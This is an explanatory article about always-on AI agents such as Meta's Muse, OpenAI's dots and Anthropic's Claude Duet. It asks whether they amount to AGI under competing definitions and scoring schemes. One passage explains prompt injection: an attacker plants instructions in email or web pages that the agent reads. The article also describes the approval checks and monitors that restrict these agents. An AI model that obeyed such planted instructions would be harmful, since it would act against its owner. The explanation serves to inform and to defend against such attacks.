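# Whether autonomous AI agents are close to artificial general intelligence, and how such claims are assessed

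## What always-on agents are and what is claimed for them

An always-on AI agent is a program that keeps working for its user after they close the app. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced one in September or October 2026, some months after interest surged in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. These agents read their users' email, fill in web forms, prepare documents and sometimes pay for things. Several executives, investors and commentators have said that such agents are artificial general intelligence (AGI), or very nearly. Others reject the claim, often after looking at the same results. AGI usually means a system with roughly human breadth of ability, though people define it in several incompatible ways.

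### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing and from later training on feedback and practice tasks. Its output can be an answer, a plan or working code, but the model by itself cannot take actions such as opening a file or sending an email. It does nothing between requests.

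An AI agent is a language model placed in a loop in which it plans, uses tools, sees the results and continues until it stops or is stopped. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it a list of tools. When the model's output contains a request to use one (a tool call), the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. OpenAI lists a fairly typical set of tools for ChatGPT agent, one of its earlier products: a web browser, a program for running code, connections to outside data such as email, and a terminal for typed commands.

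*OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication, and whose agent prepared the invoice for him. To illustrate the loop with a similar case, suppose a freelance writer explicitly asks an agent to find any article the writer delivered this quarter but never billed for, and to prepare the invoice.

The harness sends the model this goal and the list of tools. The model writes a plan, which might be to search the sent mail for delivered articles, compare them with the invoices on file and draft any missing invoices. It then makes its first tool call, a line of text that names the email search and the words to look for. The harness runs the search and adds the result, say eleven messages, to the record. The model rereads the whole record, including the goal and plan, and writes a call to the accounting program,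 which shows that one of the eleven articles has no invoice. The model drafts that invoice, and the loop stops because sending a bill needs the writer's approval.

The model itself usually decides when to end the loop. OpenAI said in January 2025 that its Computer-Using Agent, a model that operates a screen by clicking and typing, continues until it decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user. This rule doesn't guarantee that the decision is right. An agent whose email search missed a twelfth article would stop in the same way, with a tidy report. In Anthropic's own always-on agent, Claude Duet, only users can mark a task as complete, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*.

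Long jobs are also difficult because the record of the work grows with every step, and a model can read only so much at once. Developers handle this with compaction, which replaces a long record with a summary so that the agent can continue. Anthropic added compaction to its chat app in November 2025, and its *Release notes* (2026) describe it as a way to allow conversations of unlimited length, with some exceptions. The agent loses any detail left out of the summary, unless the original is still in a file or mailbox where it can look again.

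### What "always-on" adds

Earlier agents worked in sessions, each started by a person's request. ChatGPT agent's tasks usually took 5 to 30 minutes. By July 2026 OpenAI was offering ChatGPT Work, an agent that can stay with a project for hours by splitting it into smaller steps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). A person still had to start the job. Riley's tester, by contrast, never asked for his invoice. The agent found the unpaid work by itself, drafted the bill and waited.

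To work like that, an agent needs somewhere to run when its owner's laptop is shut. Meta's agent, Muse, has its own browser and runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in a data center. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the machine also stores the owner's data and the credentials for any connected service. OpenAI's agents, which it calls dots, each have a cloud computer too, and so does Claude Duet. Whoever installs OpenClaw has to arrange the hosting. According to CIO Dive, the large developers' experiments with autonomous agents came after OpenClaw's release. This fits the order of events, though OpenAI and others had been selling session-based agents well before then.

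The agent also needs memory that outlasts a conversation. Meta promises that Muse will act on details a person mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions. Memory in these products can be modest, closer to keeping notes than to a worker getting better at a job through practice. Since July 2026, Anthropic's Claude has kept its memory as categorized entries that it reads and updates during conversations, and Duet draws on the same store. Managing these notes can also be awkward. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* points out that a dot's owner cannot delete a single memory and has to delete the whole dot to clear what it has retained.

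Something also has to start the loop when nobody is typing. This can be a schedule or a change in a connected app, called a trigger. Anthropic added recurring tasks to its Cowork agent in February 2026, and by July Cowork could run them while all of the user's devices were offline. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced triggered automations on September 29, the day dots launched, and gave the example of a summary that ChatGPT prepares whenever new information arrives in a channel.

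The term "always-on" slightly overstates how these agents work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Muse "works 24/7 to get things done for you", in a message quoted by The National (2026). Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* reports that Anthropic told users Duet checks their accounts every few hours, because nonstop checking would use up their plans' limits much faster. At least in Duet's case, the cloud computer is available around the clock but the model checks accounts only periodically, so an urgent email might sit unread for an hour or two.

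What such an agent can do depends heavily on the accounts it can reach. Riley counted more than 4,000 apps available to dots at launch, and by December OpenAI was advertising over 10,000 plugins, the add-ons that connect ChatGPT to outside services. Duet started with more than 6,000. All three commercial agents can also make payments. Muse and Duet use Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Dots use ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa and offers only in the United States. Each agent's payment setup hides the owner's real card number from the agent or the shop.

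### Who can use them, and what they may not do

OpenAI has expanded access fastest. In September it launched dots for subscribers to two of its more expensive plans, excluding individual users in most of Europe. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers to its $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

| Agent | Launch in 2026 | Model at launch | Latest announced access |
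|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | September 8 | Muse Spark | Rolling out in the US, free for most uses (Meta, September) |
| Dots (OpenAI) | September 29 | GPT-6 Astra | Worldwide on Plus, Pro and Business plans; on by default for Enterprise (OpenAI, December) |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | October 21 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Research preview for US Pro and Max subscribers, through a waitlist; no wider release listed by November 12 (Anthropic) |

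All three companies restrict their agents' actions in broadly similar ways. Muse checks with its owner before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate Meta agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Owners also set permissions for each connection, so they can let Muse read their email but not send any.

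A dot's permissions depend on who started the work. Riley reports that when the agent looks for ways to help without an assignment, its connections are read-only, and it cannot send messages or change anything. Actions that could affect accounts or share information must pass an automatic check, and a monitoring system can pause the agent. The owner reviews and approves every purchase.

Anthropic has set the strictest limits. Duet should ask before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. It may not trade securities or move money between accounts, even with the owner's permission, according to Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?*. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), Anthropic also says it designed a filter to reject any request to share credit card or government identification numbers.

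None of these rules measures ability. The ban on Opus 5.5 trading shares would be the same whether or not it was good at trading. Loosening a rule doesn't necessarily mean an agent has become more capable, either. OpenAI said in December that dots had become less likely to ask for permission a user had already given, while still checking before important actions. The model's judgment may have improved, but a company can also reduce interruptions by changing a setting, which makes the agent look more autonomous without making it more capable.

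The makers' warnings about errors are more informative, though short. Anthropic concedes that Duet can misjudge urgency and misread context, and that it is weaker at personal tasks such as booking tickets. Misjudging urgency is a serious weakness because Duet sends its owner a daily list of priorities, and deciding what is urgent is most of a proactive assistant's job. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes." Meta gives no comparable warning in its launch post. It says that Muse gets better results with less effort, for instance by selling a car for more, but gives no figures for how often that happens. OpenAI's December announcement likewise calls dots faster and more reliable without giving a success rate. A buyer can learn from these documents what the agents are meant to do, but would need measurements to know how often they succeed.

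Any agent that reads email and web pages is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions where the agent will read them. The attack can work because everything the agent reads goes into the same record as its owner's request, and the model has to tell the two apart. In OpenAI's example, an agent looks through someone's calendar and email to plan a group dinner and encounters a malicious comment while researching restaurants. OpenAI lists several safeguards in ChatGPT agent but says they do not eliminate all risk. An always-on agent faces the same problem with access to more accounts and, much of the time, no one supervising it.

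Other businesses limit what agents can do. Yelp and Delta Air Lines have reportedly moved to block agents from several AI companies, citing data scraping and breaches of their terms of service. An agent may fail to book a Delta flight because the airline blocked it, and that kind of failure isn't evidence of limited intelligence.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

People who connect these products with AGI make one of two claims. The weaker claim is that always-on agents are a step toward AGI. Among the makers, Meta comes closest to this. It calls Muse "a first step", but toward "personal superintelligence", its term for a very capable AI devoted to one person's goals. The stronger claim is that such agents already are AGI, or nearly so. The venture capital firm Sequoia, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman have made versions of this claim.

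The weak claim is easy to accept because almost any improvement in software that plans and acts could count as a step toward AGI, even though AGI may still be far off. The strong claim is worth testing because it could be wrong. Companies would have most reason to make it when announcing a product, but neither Meta's launch post nor OpenAI's December announcement describes the product as AGI. Both describe a capable assistant that asks before it spends money.

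Testing the strong claim means answering a series of questions in order, because a mistake in an early answer makes the later ones unreliable. An impressive score, for example, is no help until we have settled what it is supposed to be evidence of.

1. Which definition of AGI does the speaker have in mind? The same agent can satisfy one and fail another.
2. What does working without supervision add? An agent that handles invoices at three in the morning is still handling invoices.
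3. Did the testers measure the model, or the model inside a particular harness, and who built that harness?
4. How long can the agent work alone, and how often does it succeed when the same task comes round again?
5. Would a client who had paid for the work accept it?
6. What happens on open-ended jobs in the real world, where nobody has prepared the task or written down the correct answer?
7. If the system does brilliantly in one field, as AI systems have lately done in mathematics, how much does that reveal about the rest?
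8. Who published the evidence, did anyone outside the company check it, and what does the person making the claim stand to gain?

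## Which definition of AGI the claim uses

On September 6, 2026, three days after OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" without defining AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester faults Marcus too, because he helped write a published definition of AGI but then argued from a tougher list of ten requirements, which he had set out in a bet.

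Published definitions of AGI differ widely. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that AI systems still lack essential faculties by others.

Nearly every definition compares a machine with people, and the result depends heavily on details the wording leaves out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) lists three of them: which people, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. An agent that prepares a forgotten invoice easily outdoes the freelancer who forgot it, but perhaps not a good bookkeeper. It may do well with full access to the sent mail, but badly if the freelancer agreed some of the fees by phone.

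### Matching people at tasks

In everyday use, AGI usually means a system that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. A system would meet this definition by doing so on a long enough list of tasks, but it is much less clear what would count as failing, because the person making the claim usually chooses the list.

In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) explains that a tester can combine results on several tasks by taking the average, the best or the worst. Suppose an agent scores 95 out of 100 at summarizing contracts, 90 at fixing code and 20 at booking trips. Its average is about 68, its best score 95 and its worst 20. If the maker drops trips from the test, the average rises to about 93 although the agent hasn't changed. Hernández-Orallo warns that a team choosing the problems for its own system can turn what looks like an average into a best case.

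Hernández-Orallo recommends testing a general system's abilities, meaning whether it can solve problems it has never faced. A high score on a familiar task may mostly reflect the work of the people who prepared the system for it. In this view, the chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue's research team, who had the help of a powerful computer.

The task definition has practical appeal. If an agent produces expert-level work across a wide range of office jobs, a client may not care whether it passes another test of generality. Aguilera Briones grants this argument some force but replies that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set. An outsider could remove much of the problem by publishing the list of tasks before anyone runs the test.

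Some researchers define AGI by breadth alone, at any level of skill. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser. The first large language models could barely construct an argument, but they would attempt almost anything a user typed, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman only at arithmetic. By this standard, always-on agents are AGI, and so were ordinary chatbots in 2023. Calling an agent AGI in this sense is true but gives a buyer no reason to expect good work from it.

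### Doing most paid work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which was still on the company's website in June 2026, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An agent that excelled at software and paperwork but could do little else would not meet this definition, and presumably neither would one that needed a person to approve every step.

The Charter leaves open whether the work includes nursing and bricklaying or only what people do at a computer. It gives no test for "highly autonomous" and doesn't specify whether to compare systems with an average worker or a very good one. It also leaves unclear whether AGI exists once agents could do the work or only once employers use them for it.

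Details like these can change a forecast by decades. In an expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The survey is a few years old and its dates may be far off, but a 69-year gap between two such similar descriptions is a reason to be cautious about paraphrasing an economic definition.

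Economic value is also an imprecise measure of intelligence, since a company may replace a worker with software because the software is cheap. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The paper cites a news report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. A profitable enough advertising system could meet that definition.

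OpenAI now talks less about AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April focus more on the present. OpenAI promises in *our principles* to be open about when and why those principles change. The Charter sets out no such procedure for its definition of AGI, so OpenAI could in theory revise the definition when an agent was about to meet or miss it.

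### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took another approach in 2023 with "Levels of AGI". They grade a system by how well it performs and, separately, by whether it is narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarize the upper levels:

- Competent: at least as good as the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks.
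- Expert: the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso: the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

Morris and colleagues placed the general systems of about 2024 at Emerging, the level below Competent. They call a system general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, counts as Virtuoso but narrow.

Someone can cite this framework and truthfully say that AGI exists, because it classes some existing systems as "Emerging AGI". But most earlier ideas of AGI match the higher "Competent" level. To reach that level, an agent would have to translate as well as the median translator, keep books as well as the median bookkeeper, and meet the same standard on most of the other tasks on the list. An agent that outperformed 99% of programmers but couldn't learn to use an unfamiliar program would still be a narrow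 system.

There is no agreed list of tasks for testing whether a system is AGI. Morris and colleagues describe what a future set of tests should contain but do not supply one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, acknowledges that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Rating a current agent as Competent is therefore an estimate, though it may be correct.

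According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that breadth also comes in degrees, and they propose five levels of it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a category between narrow and general, called "broad", for diverse and complex tasks in several domains. That category seems to fit Muse, dots and Duet, which handle many kinds of digital errand. If the only choices were narrow and general, reasonable people could agree on what these agents can do and still disagree about the label.

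Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, so an agent that remembers its owner's preferences by rereading notes gets the same credit as one that has learned them. They also treat autonomy as a separate scale, so an agent doesn't become more general by working unsupervised.

### Learning what it was not prepared for

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns to do tasks it was not prepared for, rather than by how well it performs, according to Aguilera Briones's summary of his view. Suppose one agent learned an obscure accounting program by practicing on a million examples, and another worked it out from the manual in an afternoon. If they now use the program equally well, an accounting test would give them the same score, but Chollet would call the second agent more intelligent.

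A system would meet this definition if it could learn new kinds of task from about as little experience as an ordinary person needs. Superb skills wouldn't be enough if each had taken an enormous amount of practice. The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to measure this with problems that people find easy and that a model can't solve by memorizing. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24% of the private problems in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. That score is too old to judge current models by, and results on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, depend heavily on the harness.

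The main detail left unstated is what counts as "not prepared for", since companies rarely publish their training data. Another is how much computing a system may use on each puzzle. Critics also suspect that the puzzles measure skill at only one kind of abstract problem. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them shows a real gap in ability. Failure does seem to show this, but success seems to be weaker evidence of general ability, since a model could master the puzzles and still be slow to learn a new office routine.

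A definition of AGI that requires efficiency can also set the standard above human level, so that most people would not meet it. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn and reason much better.

### Matching an educated adult's abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different mental tests are related. The list has ten broad abilities and leaves out physical skills. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is AGI.

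| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
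| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each score is a sum of marks for narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, and half marks for finding hidden rules in examples. It got no marks for adaptation, which the testers check with a card-sorting game where the player is told "right" or "wrong" and must infer the rule. In memory retrieval, it got 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding made-up facts.

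Hendrycks and colleagues call this pattern "jagged". A jagged system exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easier. People are uneven too, but much less so, and someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on the rest. An employer who meets a brilliant mathematician can safely assume she will remember tomorrow what they discussed today. The same assumption about a model could be badly wrong, since GPT-5 scored 10 in mathematics and 0 in memory storage.

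The zero for memory storage is the score that always-on agents seem most likely to change. In the test questions, a system has to recall a grocery list, for example, or format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. An agent that keeps notes could probably do both. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe the ability as continually learning new information, and they are wary of "capability contortions", in which one of a system's strengths hides a weakness. Their examples include feeding a model a very long record because it can't form lasting memories, and giving it a search tool because its own recall is unreliable.

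A note-keeping agent might therefore get anywhere from none to most of the 10 points for memory, depending on how strict the grader is. Even full marks for memory would only have raised GPT-5's total to 67.

These scores are also old. On August 19, 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the models that dots and Duet launched with, came out after then. We can conclude from the 57% score that a leading model had serious gaps in 2025, but we can infer very little about how many of them remain.

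The human standard is stricter than the definition suggests. A score of 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every ability on the list, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that by "well-educated" they don't mean having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably score below 100 because they are poor at rhythm or mental rotation. The sample questions are in English, and different graders can reach different totals.

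### What the average hides

Adding up ten scores lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. A system with perfect marks in nine abilities and a zero in the tenth would score 90%, which makes it seem close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% with no memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

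Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the arithmetic so that weak abilities cost more. The method uses the generalized mean, a family of averages controlled by a number *p*:

AGIₚ = [ (1/n) × Σ max(sᵢ, ε)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

Here *n* is the number of abilities, sᵢ is the score for each one, and ε is a tiny positive value that replaces any zero, because some of these averages cannot handle zeros. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When *p* is 0, it is defined as the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Two scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18.

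Nobody knows which value of *p* is right for intelligence, so Fourati averages over all of them from −1 to 1:

AGI(AUC) = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve". A perfectly even system would get the same result as before, and a jagged one gets much less. GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Fourati used an earlier published total for GPT-5, one point higher than the current 57%.)

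The 24% is less exact than it looks, because GPT-5 scores zero on memory and the result depends on what number replaces that zero. Fourati uses a floor of one millionth. A floor of 1 point out of 100 would give about 36%. With Fourati's floor, then, raising the memory score from 0 to 1 would add 12 points, more than GPT-5 could gain on the ordinary average by perfecting its memory. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, because its formula uses scores from 0 to 100, but the geometric mean it reports for GPT-5, 16%, requires scores from 0 to 1. On the printed scale, the mean would be about 10%.

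Fourati argues that the lower figure is more realistic because GPT-5 scored only 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things on different scales, and their closeness could easily be a coincidence. A stronger point is that GPT-5's standing depended on letting its strength in mathematics offset its weakness in memory. Whether that is acceptable depends on the job. An agent that answers one-off questions can get by without lasting memory, but one that manages someone's affairs for a year probably can't.

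### One claim under five definitions

Aguilera Briones offers a procedure for comparing definitions before anyone argues about a system. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Can competent people turn it into a test and agree on the result?
2. Does it require breadth, across areas fixed in advance or on tasks the system wasn't prepared for?
3. Does it make clear whether the system must act autonomously?
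4. Does it specify the standard, such as which humans the system has to match?
5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results?

The next step is a governance audit, which records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. The audit produces no score, and a financial interest doesn't make a definition false. The audit of OpenAI's Charter records that the company could benefit from declaring AGI, which helps it raise money, and from denying it, which may limit regulation. The Charter doesn't assign anyone to certify that a system is AGI.

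Aguilera Briones then considers the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. "Current" refers to the systems in studies from 2024 and 2025.

| Definition | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Can pass, if people accept the task list |
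| Paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labor broadly |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Does not pass |
| Learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Does not pass |

The claim can pass only under the task-performance definition, which also has the lowest ratings. Aguilera Briones attributes the definition's appeal to a mismatch between "a well-educated adult", which suggests a full set of abilities, and "many cognitive tasks", which lets the speaker leave out the abilities that the system lacks. GPT-5 could beat most graduates at calculus, law questions and essay writing and still be unable to remember a conversation from the day before.

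There are good reasons not to rely on the ratings. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and says that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. The claim and the task-performance definition are both composites of arguments that people commonly make. This probably makes the definition look worse, because someone writing it carefully could have named the tasks and the people.

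At least one rating also looks too high. The psychometric definition is rated "high" for being testable, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to make their own estimates of a system's score, so a second rater could reasonably mark it "partial".

The main finding holds despite these doubts because a reader can check it without the ratings. A system with a 10 in mathematics and a 0 in memory can win on a list of tasks but cannot match a full human profile. Someone claiming that an always-on agent is AGI could exploit this gap by listing what the agent did over a weekend and comparing it with "a human assistant".

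### Whether to give a verdict at all

Some researchers would rather not give a yes or no answer on whether AI agents are close to AGI. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) opposes making AGI the field's guiding aim, and the sample definitions it collects help explain why. Marcus's definition requires intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires an AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest people. A single yes or no would therefore cover both ordinary competence and something close to superintelligence.

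A profile of an agent's abilities is also more informative than a verdict on whether it is AGI. A person deciding whether to let an agent handle their taxes needs to know how often it invents figures, which the label "AGI" doesn't show. The human level may not be an important boundary anyway. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that it is "an arbitrary point."

Aguilera Briones describes a deeper objection, that "intelligence" is partly a term of approval. People who disagree about AGI often disagree about which abilities are worth having, and no test result can settle that. The field's history gives this some support. A survey two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and researchers still don't agree on one, despite the progress since then.

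Some decisions need a yes-or-no answer on whether AGI has arrived. The partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft is the clearest example. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI reportedly had the right to decide when AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI. A ten-part profile of a system's abilities would have been useless to the panel unless the contract also stated which profiles counted as AGI. A regulator whose rules begin to apply at AGI would have the same problem.

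The companies' next step weakens the reply. In April 2026 they amended the agreement again, making Microsoft's license non-exclusive and fixing the remaining payments on terms that no longer depend on technological milestones. They didn't publicly explain why, so we can only guess whether the AGI clause had proved unworkable. But the amendment shows that a contract can work largely without one. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something similar in their safety policies, which tie precautions to thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities. A bank deciding whether an always-on agent may approve loans could likewise set a maximum error rate and name an outside auditor without mentioning AGI.

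## Whether working without supervision makes an agent general

Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* makes the fullest case that autonomous agents already are AGI. The venture capital firm wrote it when GPT-5.2 was a current model, months before Muse, dots and Duet. The argument is short:

1. AGI is "the ability to figure things out".
2. Figuring things out takes some baseline knowledge, the ability to reason over it, and the ability to keep trying until something works.
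3. Agents that work at length have all of these. Their knowledge comes from training on text, their reasoning from extra computing time before they answer, and their repeated attempts from the agent loop.
4. Therefore such agents are "functionally AGI".

"We are investors," Sequoia writes in the essay, and it disclaims any authority to offer a technical definition. A venture capital firm profits when the companies it backs grow, and Sequoia ends the essay by urging founders to build products on these agents. The argument could still be right, but the definition needs checking because the rest of the argument depends on it.

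### Checking the premises

The definition doesn't specify which things an AGI can figure out, or how well. If "things" means some things, a chess program qualifies. If it means most things an educated adult could work out, the definition is reasonable, but Sequoia then needs evidence from that whole range. Its essay lists products that a company can "hire" in nine fields, including a law associate, a recruiter and a security tester. The list doesn't show that any one of these products could do all nine jobs. Some of them may run on the same general models, which would help Sequoia's case, but the essay doesn't test a single agent across the nine fields.

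The second premise may well describe what figuring things out requires, but it doesn't follow that those abilities are enough. A new employee could be knowledgeable, logical and persistent and still fail because they forget last week's instructions or don't notice when a task is beyond their ability.

Sequoia supports the third premise with a story about a founder who asks his agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches LinkedIn, finds job titles uninformative, and looks for conference talks on YouTube instead. It then checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter, and which of them have been posting less, since that might mean they are unhappy at work. After 31 minutes it has one name and a draft email. The story is a good example of an agent changing its approach without instructions. But Sequoia doesn't identify the founder or the agent,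 or say whether the candidate wanted the job. She may have been posting less for another reason, such as a vacation.

The essay also concedes that agents hallucinate, lose context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach. It says in one passage that agents can work autonomously for hours, as people do, but in another Sequoia tells founders that their agents can "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes." Agents now work for longer, but at the time the second estimate undercut the first. The essay makes a plausible case that repeated attempts let a model solve problems it couldn't solve in one attempt, but it doesn't settle how many kinds of problem this applies to.

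### Autonomy without breadth, and breadth without autonomy

A program can be extremely autonomous and still do only one thing. A small program that backs up a company's files every night, for example, can run for ten years without anyone touching it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar case, an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision but whose only tool is a calculator. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) places a digital agronomist at the top of its autonomy scale because it manages planting, irrigation and harvests with no human oversight, although all its work is farming.

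Conversely, a system might be able to translate a contract, diagnose a software fault and plan a wedding, but do nothing until someone types a request. Adding a timer that started it every half hour would not increase the range of tasks it could do.

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels according to the user's role. They keep the model, tools and request the same across the levels. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out.

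| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarizes reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work. The user can edit the plan or take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but regularly asks for advice. The user can request changes but can't take over. |
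| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers the report. The user can read its activity logs and switch it off. |

Because the model is equally capable in every row, whoever builds or deploys the agent partly decides its level. Muse, dots and Duet seem closest to level 4 when they prepare a purchase and wait for approval. Removing that approval step would move them up a level.

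An agent's ability still limits how much autonomy it can usefully have. An agent that makes frequent mistakes is of little use at level 5, where nobody can correct it. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an "assisted evaluation", in which testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it misses a target success rate, they let a user approve or reject its actions, then let the user give it advice, and keep adding help until it reaches the target. The least help it needs to reach the target determines its level.

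This test doesn't quite match their definition, which treats autonomy as a matter of design, because how much help an agent needs depends heavily on how good it is. For judging a claim about AGI, the help an agent needs is a more useful measure than the autonomy it was designed to have, provided the testers try many kinds of task. They need that variety because the backup program would reach level 5 on a test made up entirely of backups.

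Giving an agent the means to act alone doesn't ensure that it will use them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents based on Claude Opus and the open model Kimi K2.5 around the clock during a two-week study. Every 30 minutes, a "heartbeat" started each agent's loop and pointed it to a checklist that it could edit. The agents could have used the checklist to break projects into steps and work through them, but they very rarely did. They kept asking for detailed instructions, and one did so even though its owner had told it to act autonomously.

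Shapira and colleagues rate these agents at level 2 on Mirsky's scale, which runs from 0 to 5. A level 2 system handles well-defined sub-tasks alone, while a level 3 system also recognizes when it can't do a job and hands it over to a person. Mirsky is a coauthor of the paper, so the rating probably uses the scale as intended.

Bugs stopped many heartbeats and scheduled tasks from running, which may explain some of the agents' passivity, though the passivity continued after a software update. One agent did set up an email service over several hours, researching providers and correcting its own mistakes. Newer agents may also take more initiative, as Riley's tester found when a dot drafted an invoice he had forgotten. But in February 2026, an agent could run 24 hours a day and still mostly wait for instructions.

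### What persistence adds

An agent that keeps running can do some jobs that a chatbot can't, however clever the chatbot is. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Bret Greenstein, an executive at the consulting firm West Monroe, had an agent arrange a pickup of his dry cleaning. It emailed the cleaner, agreed on a time, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told him when it was done. Most of the errand was waiting, and an agent whose session ended after the first email would have missed the reply.

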